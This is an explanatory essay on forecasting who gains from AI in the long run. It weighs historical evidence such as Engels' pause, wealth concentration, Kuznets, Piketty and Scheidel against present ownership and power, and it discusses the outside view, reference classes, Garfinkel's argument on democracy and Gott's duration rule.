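# Historical trends and present power as evidence in long-run technology forecasts

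## The question and the two kinds of evidence

A long-run technology forecast is a claim about how a technology will change a society over decades or centuries, including how rich people will be, how evenly they will share the wealth, and who will govern them. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) draw on two main kinds of evidence. One is the historical record of earlier technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers. The other is the present distribution of wealth and power, including who owns the companies that build AI. Many people who study the historical record conclude that the gains from technology eventually reach most people, but the present distribution leads many observers to conclude that a few people may keep the gains from AI.

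Economists have not settled the matter. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Ajay Agrawal, one of its organisers, says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that it is still undecided whether AI "broadly elevates global living standards or severely concentrates wealth".

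The argument from history is that past technologies raised living standards widely, so AI will too. *The AI Revolution Will Bring Prosperity*, a newspaper article by Solon and the former US senator Phil Gramm, calls the past "our only window into the future" and points to Britain between 1840 and 1900. Over those sixty years, real wages doubled, the average lifespan rose from roughly 41 years to 50, and employment grew by 80%, a little less than the population, which doubled.

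The argument from present power is that a few people own and control AI, so they will keep the gains. Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for his work on institutions, divides institutions into inclusive ones, which broaden participation and reward innovation, and extractive ones, which let people at the top take value from everyone else. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports Acemoglu's view that today's AI hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, are close to purely extractive, with concentrated ownership and a strong hold over their regulators. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, adds that AI is arriving in an already oligarchic society.

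Both arguments leave out a premise. We can't conclude anything about AI from the fact that steam and electricity raised living standards unless we assume that AI will affect the economy in roughly the same way. Likewise, the fact that a few people own AI doesn't show who will be rich in 2100 unless owners tend to stay owners. This second premise is itself a claim about history, so the argument from present power also depends on evidence from the past.

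### Living standards, shares and control

A more basic problem is that the two arguments may not be about the same thing. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, complains that many articles on AI deal with "everything mixed up". When forecasting who gains, it helps to separate three outcomes. Absolute living standards are what people can consume, and how long and how well they live, compared with the past. Relative shares are the parts of total income or wealth that different groups hold. Political control is the power to make decisions that bind everyone else, and to remove the people who make them.

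An invented example shows how much the first two can diverge. An economy has 100 people and a total income of 1,000 units a year, of which the poorer fifty receive 20%. A new technology then raises total income tenfold, while the poorer half's share falls to 10%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 10,000 | ×10 |
| Bottom half's share | 20% | 10% | ×0.5 |
| Average income, bottom half | 4 | 20 | ×5 |
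| Average income, top half | 16 | 180 | ×11.25 |

The average income rises tenfold, but the poorer half's income rises only fivefold because its share of the total halves. Someone who predicted that the technology would make ordinary people much richer was right. So was someone who predicted that the rich would pull away, since the average member of the top half used to earn four times as much as the average member of the bottom half and now earns nine times as much. The two outcomes that Agrawal joins with "or" could both happen.

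The change in a group's average income is the growth of total income multiplied by the change in the group's share, here 10 × 0.5 = 5. The two predictions conflict only when this product falls below 1, which means the group gets poorer. With tenfold growth, the bottom half's share would have to drop from 20% to under 2%. With little growth, almost any loss of share is enough. In Lichtenberg's interview, Acemoglu puts the near-term gain from AI at 1% or 1.5% of GDP. If total income rose by 1.5% and nothing else changed, a fall in the bottom half's share from 20% to 19.7% would cancel that group's gain. So a forecaster who cares about living standards should worry more about distribution if she expects a modest boom than if she expects an enormous one.

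Fortune reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the Financial Times that AI will bring massive unemployment and soaring profits, and will make "a few people much richer and most people poorer". That forecast directly contradicts Solon and Gramm on living standards, so the two views can't be reconciled by saying they concern different outcomes. For Hinton to be right, most people's share of the total would have to shrink faster than the total grows.

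Averages can hide large differences between people. With a mean of 20 in the bottom half, some of the fifty could still have nothing. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes the British hand-loom weavers, whose wages rose when machines made yarn cheap and collapsed when machines took over the weaving. British wages later rose, but too late to help these weavers.

We also need to specify what "relative shares" are shares of. Social Europe's *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* covers a study by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors of more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received an AI assistant. Productivity rose by 15% overall and by around 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. If pay follows productivity, wages in such a job become more equal. The article also warns that automation raises the return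 to wealth, and that a handful of companies owning the best models could collect a toll from the entire economy. Total incomes, which include profits, could therefore become less equal even as wages become more equal.

The table does not show political control, which could take very different forms with every number unchanged. In one version, the hundred people vote on taxes and can overturn last year's decision. In another, one man owns the machines and pays the others an allowance that he can stop at any time. Incomes are identical in both versions unless he stops it. This difference matters for actual proposals. Basu, in *Why a universal basic income is not enough*, writes that the richest 0.001% of people hold three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity, and that a few technology tycoons are gaining political influence to match. A basic income would lift people above a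 minimum but would not narrow that gap, so he wants everyone to own a share of the world's profits instead.

*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects a debate between two economists who both fear concentrated control of AI but disagree about what causes it. Acemoglu holds that democratic institutions should decide the direction of a technology this important, and that leaving it to experts could be dangerous. To limit AI's dangers, he favours confining AI systems to safe uses. Joshua Gans shares some of this concern but objects to the remedy because he thinks it would leave experimentation in the hands of a few.

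### Trends, distributions and two ways of forecasting

A historical trend is the direction in which a measured quantity moved over a stated period, such as the doubling of British real wages between 1840 and 1900. The choice of period matters a lot. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose, and began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. A series that begins in 1840 leaves out most of that stagnation.

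The present distribution is who holds how much wealth, income, productive capacity or political control now. Basu's figure for the richest 0.001% describes part of it. Unlike a trend, the distribution doesn't show whether these holdings are growing or shrinking, so a forecaster who predicts from it also has to supply an account of how they change.

The remaining terms come from the psychology of forecasting, and a story in Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* explains them. In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked every member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about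 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten.

The team's own guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the causes and mechanisms at work in the case at hand, such as the chapters written, the chapters left and the hours in the week. Fox's answer supplied an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases, with little use of the details of this one. The similar cases, here the other curriculum teams, form the reference class. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Here, the base rate of failure was 40%. Collins explains in *The outside view* that, in the simplest version, the forecast equals the average outcome in the class.

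Kahneman's team took eight more years. He calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke that proves nothing about the method. He claims more generally that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far off. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had set out the distinction in 1993 in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, where they argued that decision makers treat their problems as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and become too optimistic because they anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. "Outside view" has since picked up looser meanings, according to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The narrow meaning is more useful because it requires the forecaster to say which cases she is counting.

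It is tempting to match the pairs up, with historical trends as the outside view and present power as the inside view. They don't match. Somebody who asks how often the richest families or ruling parties of the past kept their position for a century is using present power and taking an outside view of it. Somebody who explains that cheap AI will lower the price of medicine, and works out from there who benefits, takes an inside view and may reach a cheerful conclusion without mentioning the Industrial Revolution. The kind of evidence and the way of reasoning from it are separate choices. (So is the choice of class, since any case belongs to many classes whose base rates differ.)

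### Why the horizon matters

"Long-run" can mean anything from a few decades to several centuries, and the same fact can be excellent evidence at one end of that range and nearly worthless at the other. Suppose a group's advantage shrinks by a tenth every decade. After ten years 90% of it remains, so today's ranking is a very good guide. About 35% remains after a hundred years, and about 0.5% after five hundred. If the advantage instead shrinks by a hundredth every decade, about 60% remains after five hundred years. These two invented rates give similar results over ten years but very different ones over five hundred, so a forecast for the far future depends heavily on a rate of decay that is hard to measure over a short period.

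Trends have roughly the opposite weakness. Technology and living standards rose together over two centuries, but workers gained little for whole decades within that period. A trend line fitted to the full two centuries would have misled a weaver about his own working life.

One way to reconcile the two arguments is to apply them to different periods. In *Will AI increase or ease inequality?*, Rafizadeh argues that companies and countries that already have chips, electricity and capital will collect the early gains, and that the large number of people left out will later press governments and companies to spread those gains. This is a reasonable guess about the order of events, but it assumes that large numbers of excluded people will keep enough power to influence those decisions, which people who worry about AI doubt.

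The division also depends on the change being slow. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) gives growth rates from three scenarios by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. If each rate held, total output would rise tenfold in about 97, 44 and 16 years. The Independent Institute's review of a book by the economist Daniel Waldenström cites his estimate that Western countries are nearly ten times richer than a century ago, in wealth rather than income. At 2.4% a year, today's owners will have died before the tenfold rise is complete. At 15.4%, in a scenario that also includes 12% unemployment, most of them will be alive and may still be in charge. A century of change would then fit inside the period for which the present distribution is a good guide, and knowing that advantages fade over centuries would be of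 little use.

### What a forecaster still has to find out

The first step is to establish how strong each kind of evidence is, separately for living standards, shares and control. The historical record is thinner than two hundred years of data suggest. Kishtainy counts only three industrial revolutions before AI, built on steam, electricity and computing. He adds that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century, so the computing case is not a clear success for workers.

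A forecast based on history also depends on whether the process that produced the past still holds, and people who agree about what happened can disagree about what that process was. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, points to the years from 1947 to 1973, when US productivity grew by about 3% a year, enough to double over the period, and most people's wages rose quickly. He credits institutions, above all unions, to which roughly a third of private-sector workers belonged in the 1950s. Gramm and Solon, in a passage available in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2025), instead stress that the British and American governments of the nineteenth century were small and mostly did not intervene, and they fear that today's larger ones will get in the way. If Baker is right, weak unions are a reason to doubt that the pattern will repeat, whereas Gramm and Solon's account would make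 robot taxes a reason for doubt. AI may also differ from earlier technologies. The economic historian Louis Hyman, in *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, asks whether it will raise or lower the demand for workers and whether a few people will control it or many will have access to it, and past technologies may have differed from one another in these respects.

The last problem is how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. When he asked how his team compared with the others, Fox replied that it was below average, "but not by much", and the forecast became slightly more pessimistic. In a forecast about AI, the base rate might come from earlier technologies and the adjustment from the present concentration of wealth and power. But Fox could judge the size of the adjustment because he knew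 several other teams. Nobody has watched several economies go through a transition to advanced AI, so forecasters need another way to estimate the size of this adjustment.

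## What history shows about who gains from technology

Over the past two centuries, living standards rose for most people. Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions and why it matters* (2016) cites estimates by the historian Michail Moatsos that nearly 80% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, about half in 1950 and under 10% in 2019. He counts the food that farmers grow for themselves, so nobody leaves poverty in his figures merely by starting to earn cash. The share of newborns who died before the age of five fell from about 43% in 1800 to 4% in 2021.

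English records go back much further, and for most of that time they show no such improvement. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, followed the wages of building workers and found no trend in their buying power before 1800, although he thinks technology began to advance about 160 years earlier, around 1640. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that higher incomes lead to a larger population, which pushes wages back down. Our World in Data puts average income in England between 1270 and 1650 at £1,051 a year in today's prices. The average in the UK is now over £30,000.

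The argument from history therefore depends on the period since about 1800. University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which describes a database of historical national incomes, dates the acceleration of the world economy to the years after 1820. The early figures are rough. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) includes a warning from the database's compilers that no official statistics before 1900 cover everything in GDP, and that much research on pre-industrial economies infers income per person from wages and the size of towns. We can't use a series built that way to test whether wages kept up with income.

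### Engels' pause

Britain industrialised first, but its workers waited a long time for the benefits. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with the average real wage, which is the wage adjusted for the cost of living. The last row of this table compounds Allen's figures for the two periods.

| Britain | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
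| 1780–1900 | +177% | +150% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 described industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow at all. Over the whole 120 years, wages rose almost as much as output, but a labourer who was twenty in 1800 was fifty before the average wage began to rise.

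Later research has made the pause look smaller. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates Allen's 46% growth in output per worker as 39%, and gets 38% from newer data. Real wage growth is less certain. For the same sixty years, Crafts lists estimates of 12%, 18% (with Allen's own cost-of-living index), 35% and 46.5%. On the lowest estimate, wages rose less than a third as much as output per worker, while the highest, from later work by Clark, implies there was no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two high estimates, and Allen also finds Clark's figures unconvincing, so some pause probably happened.

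Crafts disagrees with Allen more sharply about shares. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to owners of capital rose from 20% to over 40%. Crafts objects that this calculation uses the wrong prices. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers buy, such as bread, shows how well they live, but measuring their share of output requires comparing wages with the prices of what the economy produces. The two sets of prices diverged because British exports such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, wages rose by 27.1% relative to the cost of living but by 39.8% relative to the price of British output, while output per worker rose by 43.9%.

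On Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income fell from 61% in 1770 to 55.8% in 1800, then recovered to 60.2% by 1860. The share going to profits rose from 17.2% to 31.3%, but factory owners gained mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. British workers could therefore go decades with little improvement in their living standards without losing much of their share of national income.

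The lessons of the pause in wage growth for later technologies depend on its cause. Some historians blame bad luck: poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause is weak evidence about technology. Crafts points to population growth of 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. He calculates that growth this fast would have cut real wages by about 25% in the pre-industrial economy. Real wages instead rose by 11.6%, so technology may have helped workers considerably even while their wages barely moved.

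Allen's own explanation is a shortage of capital. In his model, factories need workers and capital in nearly fixed proportions. If wages rise by 10% relative to the return on capital, firms increase their capital per worker by only about 2%. New techniques made each worker more productive, but the country needed more machines, buildings and housing to use that extra productivity. Capital became scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment came from capitalists, who saved about a fifth of their profits, and from landlords, who saved about 14% of their rents. Rising profits paid for more capital until there was enough around the middle of the century. After that, wages rose along with productivity.

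Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860 and used it to simulate the years between. It reproduces the date when wages began to catch up, although he hadn't built that date in and the model includes no unions, elections or labour laws. That is impressive for such a simple model, but it also produces a large fall in labour's share, which didn't happen if Crafts is right.

Crafts also concludes that the industrial revolution is a poor template for AI. Steam engines added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and their contribution did not peak until the third quarter of the century, nearly a hundred years after James Watt's patent. ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours new technology, cites Crafts's paper against people who use the period to argue that workers will wait half a century for the gains from AI. The objection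 is fair, but it applies to optimists too. If technology changed the British economy slowly, the eventual gains of British workers are weak evidence about a technology that changes an economy quickly.

### How wealth became less concentrated, and then more

The share of wealth held by the richest has not moved steadily in one direction. In Asia Times, the economist Peng Zhou writes that the richest 1% in Britain held as much as 70% of the country's wealth in the nineteenth century, 15% by 1979 and more than 20% today. The next table converts those shares into the ratio of the top 1%'s average wealth to everyone else's.

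| Britain | Share of top 1% | Share of other 99% | Ratio of average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth-century peak | 70% | 30% | 231 to 1 |
| 1979 | 15% | 85% | 17 to 1 |
| Today | 20% | 80% | 25 to 1 |

The wealth gap has widened by nearly half since 1979 but is still about a ninth of what it was at its peak. Wealth therefore appears to be concentrating over the last forty years but spreading out over the last 150.

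The United States and continental Europe followed the same broad course. Wealth was very concentrated before 1914, less so by the middle of the century, and more so again from about 1980, above all in the United States. (The American peak came a little later than the European one. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 1.5% of American GDP.)

British evidence from before 1895 is thin, and Zhou drew that part of his chart as a guess based on the Kuznets curve, a theory about how inequality changes as countries develop. The chart therefore can't be used to test whether Kuznets was right about the nineteenth century.

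### Why the wealth shares fell

In the 1950s, the American economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality rises early in development and later falls. His best-known explanation is that workers move from farms to better-paid jobs in towns. For example, 100 farmers earning 1 each might gradually move to factory jobs paying 4.

| Factory workers | Total income | Share of the best-paid ten |
|---|---|---|
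| 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 130 | 31% |
| 50 | 250 | 16% |
| 100 | 400 | 10% |

In Kuznets's theory, inequality is highest when a few people have the new jobs, and it disappears once everyone has one. The calculation leaves out wars, taxes and strikes. If no shock comes, the simple version of the theory predicts that rich countries stay fairly equal, while the version with repeated waves predicts that a new technology sets off another rise and fall in inequality. The rise since 1980 rules out the simple version but not the one with repeated waves, which predicts a fall only if most workers eventually get the new and better jobs.

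Thomas Piketty, the French economist who wrote *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, argued that Kuznets had mistaken an exceptional period for a law. Piketty starts from the claim that the return on wealth, r, usually exceeds the growth rate of the economy, g. Suppose a fortune earns 5% a year and its owner spends a fifth of the return. The fortune grows by 4% a year, and if the economy grows by 2%, the fortune doubles relative to national income in about 35 years. But if the owner spends three-fifths of the return, the fortune only keeps pace with the economy. Piketty (2025) points out in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* that r > g is therefore not enough by itself to explain very concentrated wealth, so he adds that the rich save more of their income or earn higher returns than other people.

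Piketty argues that two world wars and the Depression broke up the old fortunes, and that heavy taxes kept owners from rebuilding them. Top income tax rates reached 80–90% in the largest economies. He expects wealth to concentrate again unless there are more shocks or governments tax it heavily.

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the large reductions in inequality over thousands of years came from mass-mobilisation wars, violent revolutions, state collapse and deadly epidemics. His argument implies that if none of these happens, wealth will stay concentrated or become more so, even with peaceful reform.

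Piketty's explanation is hard to separate from Scheidel's with twentieth-century data. Britain's wealth share was at its low in 1979, 34 years after the Second World War ended, which taxes and the welfare state can explain but bombing can't. But Piketty writes that income taxes became steep in the wake of the First World War, so a supporter of Scheidel can count the taxes as an effect of the violence. The rich countries also went through the same wars and depression, so a dozen national wealth series that all fall at the same time are closer to one observation than to twelve.

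China offers a longer record. Zhou, with Qiang Wu and Guangyu Tong, converted the recorded pay of officials and peasants into rice and compared the two over 2,000 years. The gap widened when new techniques such as iron ploughs raised output, and it shrank in times of war and rebellion, when the court cut officials' pay and everyone became poorer. That fits Scheidel well. But the gap also narrowed for a peaceful reason. Examinations opened official careers to commoners, competition for posts increased, and officials' pay fell. (The measure covers pay and not wealth, which some officials hid in land.)

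Piketty has become more hopeful. He now describes a long movement towards equality since the 1780s, which in some respects continued after 1980, and he credits revolts, unions, elections and the laws they produced. He says that whether it continues depends on whether people can organise to demand it, and he is tempted to believe they will. He thinks environmental problems and demands for economic and climate justice, especially from poorer countries, are likely to push strongly towards equality, though he calls the exact path very uncertain. Neither of these pressures concerns AI, so a forecaster who accepts his account still has to judge how likely people are to organise in this way in an economy with advanced AI.

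### Acemoglu and Johnson on bargaining power

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson survey a thousand years of inventions and argue that the gains spread to workers when a technology raised demand for labour and workers had enough bargaining power to claim a share of what they produced. Better technology does not guarantee either condition.

The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, helped slavery expand in the American South, according to an article in the Cyprus Mail. It raised planters' demand for labour, but the enslaved workers couldn't leave or bargain and gained nothing. Better ploughs did little for medieval peasants either, because rulers took the extra output and used it to build cathedrals. Zhou independently found a similar case in Han China, where iron ploughs doubled harvests and landlords took most of the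 increase.

Self-checkouts fail the other condition. Johnson argues that they make groceries no cheaper and create no new work, so the only change is that the shop pays fewer cashiers. Even a strong union would have little to bargain over, since the machines add almost nothing to output.

The railways are a less convincing case. Johnson says that British society at large benefited from them because they arrived during a period of rapid democratic reform. Yet Allen's figures show real wages already growing 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, when most working men still could not vote. Allen's model produces that upturn from capital accumulation alone. Bargaining power might better explain the years from 1860 to 1900, when real wages grew 1.61% a year and output per worker only 1.03%. But cheap American grain also lowered the price of bread in those years, which raised real wages regardless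 of workers' bargaining power.

The wages of hand-loom weavers are another difficulty for the emphasis on bargaining power. Demand for their labour explains why their wages rose when machines took over spinning and collapsed when power looms took over weaving. Crafts reports that weavers earned 75 old pence a week in 1770, 276 in 1805 and 75 again in 1830. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Their pay peaked while unions were illegal and was back where it started six years after Parliament legalised unions in 1824. Wartime inflation exaggerates the peak, but if bargaining power had driven their wages, we would still expect the opposite timing.

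Crafts also challenges some of Acemoglu's evidence. In a 2019 paper with Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu cited industrial Britain as a place where workers waited a long time for the gains while their share of income fell. If the share hardly fell, as Crafts finds, Britain is more an example of slow progress than of owners taking the gains.

A more general danger is circular reasoning. If a historian infers from rising wages that workers had power, no case could ever count against the theory. Testing it requires a measure of power that doesn't depend on wages, such as union membership, the right to vote or the legal freedom to leave an employer. By that standard, the cotton gin is strong evidence and the railways are weak evidence. The American boom after 1947, which Baker credits to unions, falls between them, because productivity was also growing quickly and we can't tell from one country in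 one period whether unions or productivity growth raised wages.

If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the two arguments that this subject began with no longer support opposite conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gains from seven of ten past technologies spread widely. They spread in all six cases where workers had bargaining power, but in only one of the four where workers had none.

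| | Gains spread | Gains did not spread | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers had power | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Workers lacked power | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| All ten | 7 | 3 | 70% |

The optimist's 70% is a correct count, but a forecaster who believes that workers will lack power when AI arrives should start from 25%, which also comes from history. She uses the present distribution of power to choose the row of the table. This is harder with real cases than in the invented table, because there are few of them and they don't sort so neatly.

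### Gains without worker power

The opposing view is that general-purpose technologies, which most industries can use, have brought broad gains under many different institutions. The best evidence comes from the twentieth century. Axios' *A look at global generational growth* (2019) cites calculations by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, showing that the average person was 4.4 times richer than in 1950. Income per person had risen about 32-fold in South Korea and 30-fold in Taiwan. Much of that growth happened under the authoritarian governments that ruled both places until the late 1980s and restricted unions. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from about half in 1950, when only a quarter of people lived in democracies, to under a tenth.

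Averages can't show how South Korean workers did compared with factory owners, so these figures don't refute the claim that power determines shares. They do count against the stronger claim that workers need bargaining power before technology can raise their living standards. Acemoglu and Johnson could reasonably reply that export factories in South Korea and Taiwan needed a great many workers, so demand for labour was high. But that would make demand for labour the main explanation for the workers' gains, as the weavers' wages also suggest. The cotton gin shows the limit of this explanation, since rising demand for labour doesn't help people who are not free to sell their own.

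Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, applies the optimistic view to AI. He treats AI as the latest wave of innovation and compares it with electricity, whose largest benefits came from raising productivity in almost every other industry. He thinks AI can bring unprecedented prosperity in the long run, with job losses, shifts in income and more concentrated markets along the way. But he writes that the outcome will depend on laws and policies as well as on what the technology can do, so his view is closer to Acemoglu and Johnson's than his comparison with electricity suggests.

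His description of AI also weakens that comparison. He says earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and made human thinking more valuable, whereas AI, which he calls synthetic labour, increasingly replaces the thinking. British factory hands, Lancashire weavers before the power loom and South Korean factory workers all gained because the new equipment needed people to work with it. An economy that can buy synthetic labour may not need more people as it grows, and past general-purpose technologies provide little evidence about what happens to wages in that case.

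## Choosing the past cases to compare with

In the invented example of ten technologies, the base rate was 70% for all ten and 25% for the four in which workers lacked power. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) discusses a version in which one event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't settle which class to use.

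A class that closely resembles the case at hand is a more natural comparison, but it contains fewer cases, so each one affects the base rate more. If one more of the four technologies had spread its gains, the base rate would rise from 25% to 50% for that group, but only from 70% to 80% for all ten. A forecaster who narrows the class until it contains only advanced AI has no past cases left.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem becomes milder when someone makes many predictions at once. An insurer, for example, can group its customers in several ways and keep the grouping that best predicted last year's claims. But the paper accepts that statistics can't solve the problem for an individual case, and the long-run future of a society is an individual case.

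### Garfinkel's argument about democracy

In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries, even though the number of democracies has risen for about two centuries and many people expect the rise to last. He is writing about what he calls "proper democracy", in which voters choose the most important figures in the state, at least indirectly, a large portion of the population can vote, and the votes count more or less equally.

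He starts from the roughly 5,000-year history of states, nearly all of which were dictatorships until about 200 years ago. A few small ones, most famously in Greece, came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries, but states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the influence of larger neighbours. Even the modern rise of democracy included a period of major backsliding.

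Other trends have lasted for centuries and then reversed. European witch-hunting began to grow rapidly in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel also lists trends that have lasted much longer. The spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states have not reversed. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years before nearly all of them became Christian.

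Garfinkel ends his argument by explaining the causes with a theory from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters than from a revolt. Industrialisation made voters less of a threat to elites and revolt more of one. Peasants can divide a landlord's estate among themselves, but dividing a car factory would probably ruin it, and the owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial elites also gain from the schools that voters demand, since they need educated workers. Meanwhile, ordinary people moved to cities, where they could organise, and served in mass armies, so refusing their demands became riskier.

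Full automation could undo these changes. Strikes would have no force if machines did the work, and elites would have little reason to fear a revolt that machines could suppress. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because many people would live on welfare payments and might vote for much more redistribution.

Readers often quote the post's estimate of 4 in 5, which appears in the final endnote with several conditions. Assuming that in a thousand years at least a million people still exist and still largely govern themselves, Garfinkel gives "something like a 4-in-5 chance" that the portion of people living under proper democracy will be substantially lower than today, when it is between 10% and 50%, depending on the definition. The estimate therefore leaves out futures in which humans have died out or AI systems rule, and it doesn't require democracy to disappear. Garfinkel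 later lowered it to 65%, which he called a "mostly made-up credence", because 4 in 5 felt too high.

He is more optimistic about the next few decades. In the comments he gave about a 70% chance that the average country would be more democratic in 2050, as measured by Polity, a dataset that scores political regimes. He didn't expect automation to do much harm by then unless AI progress was very rapid.

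Garfinkel says that the rarity of democracy in history is the main reason for his long-run estimate. If the recent rise is mostly cultural, he expects a return to the old pattern within a thousand years. If it has economic causes, he thinks future economic changes are at best about as likely to help democracy as to harm it. He doesn't put numbers on these steps, but suppose a decline is 90% likely if the rise is cultural and 50% likely if it is economic. A forecaster who is 75% sure that the rise is cultural gets 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%. One who is 37.5% sure gets 65%. The difference between Garfinkel's two estimates could therefore come entirely from a change of mind about why democracy spread.

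### Counting years and counting trends

One reader replied that there were two reference classes to consider. We can ask how common democracy has been, or how long trends tend to last once they have run for two centuries. The reader accepted that the history of states suggests poor prospects for democracy, but pointed out that Garfinkel had given no statistics on trends. He had written that centuries-long trends "often" reverse, which could be true of dozens of trends even if only 5% of such trends ever reversed. The reader suggested staying closer to 50% until somebody had checked.

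Democracy has been common for about 200 of the 5,000 years in which states have existed, or 4%. Using that share as a forecast gives a 4% chance that democracy will be common a thousand years from now. Because this method ignores the present, it also gives a 4% chance for next year, which is far too low, since democracy is common today and won't vanish everywhere in twelve months. The method makes sense only for a date so distant that today's political systems no longer affect the outcome, and we don't know whether a thousand years is long enough.

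Counting trends takes the present into account, but nobody has a good list of trends to count. One substitute is a formula by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit wasn't special, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall's future would be three times as long as its past if he was at the start of that middle half, and a third as long if he was at the end. He therefore predicted with 50% confidence that the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

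Gott (1993) turned this argument into a general rule. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least another Y years is T/(T + Y). For democracy, with T = 200 and Y = 1,000, the chance is 200/1,200, or about 17%. Democracy can last another thousand years only if the past two centuries are at most the first sixth of its life, and the chance of that is one in six if we are observing it at a random point.

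| Years from now | Chance from counting years | Chance from Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 95% |
| 100 | 4% | 67% |
| 200 | 4% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 17% |
| 4,800 | 4% | 4% |

The two methods give very different answers for the next century and agree only after 4,800 years. At a thousand years, Gott's rule gives an 83% chance that the trend will have ended, close to Garfinkel's original 4 in 5, although he did not use the rule. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the spread of democracy could stop once every country had become democratic, or democracy could collapse and recover within the thousand years.

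The result also depends on when the trend began. Most of today's democracies are much younger than 200 years. If we count from a century ago, the chance that the trend lasts another thousand years falls to 100/1,100, or 9%.

### When Gott's rule fails

Gott tested a version of his rule on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993. The rule gives a 95% chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. It was right for 94.55% of the leaders, with one case still undecided, but its ranges are very wide. For a leader who had been in office for five years, the range runs from about seven weeks to 195 years, so the prediction could fail only if the leader lost power within about seven weeks.

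The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule is badly wrong for many individual cases. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he imagines a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday. The rule gives her a 50% chance of living beyond 100 and a one in three chance of living beyond 150. We know from human lifespans that these figures are wrong.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains how Gott's rule can do well across a large group and still fail for individual members. Of all the things in progress at a random moment, whatever they are, a sixth will be in the first sixth of their lives. This follows from arithmetic, so Gott's success with a mixed group of new and old leaders is not surprising. But once we know the age of a particular thing, its chance of lasting depends on how long things of that kind usually last, and Gott's rule contains no information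 about that.

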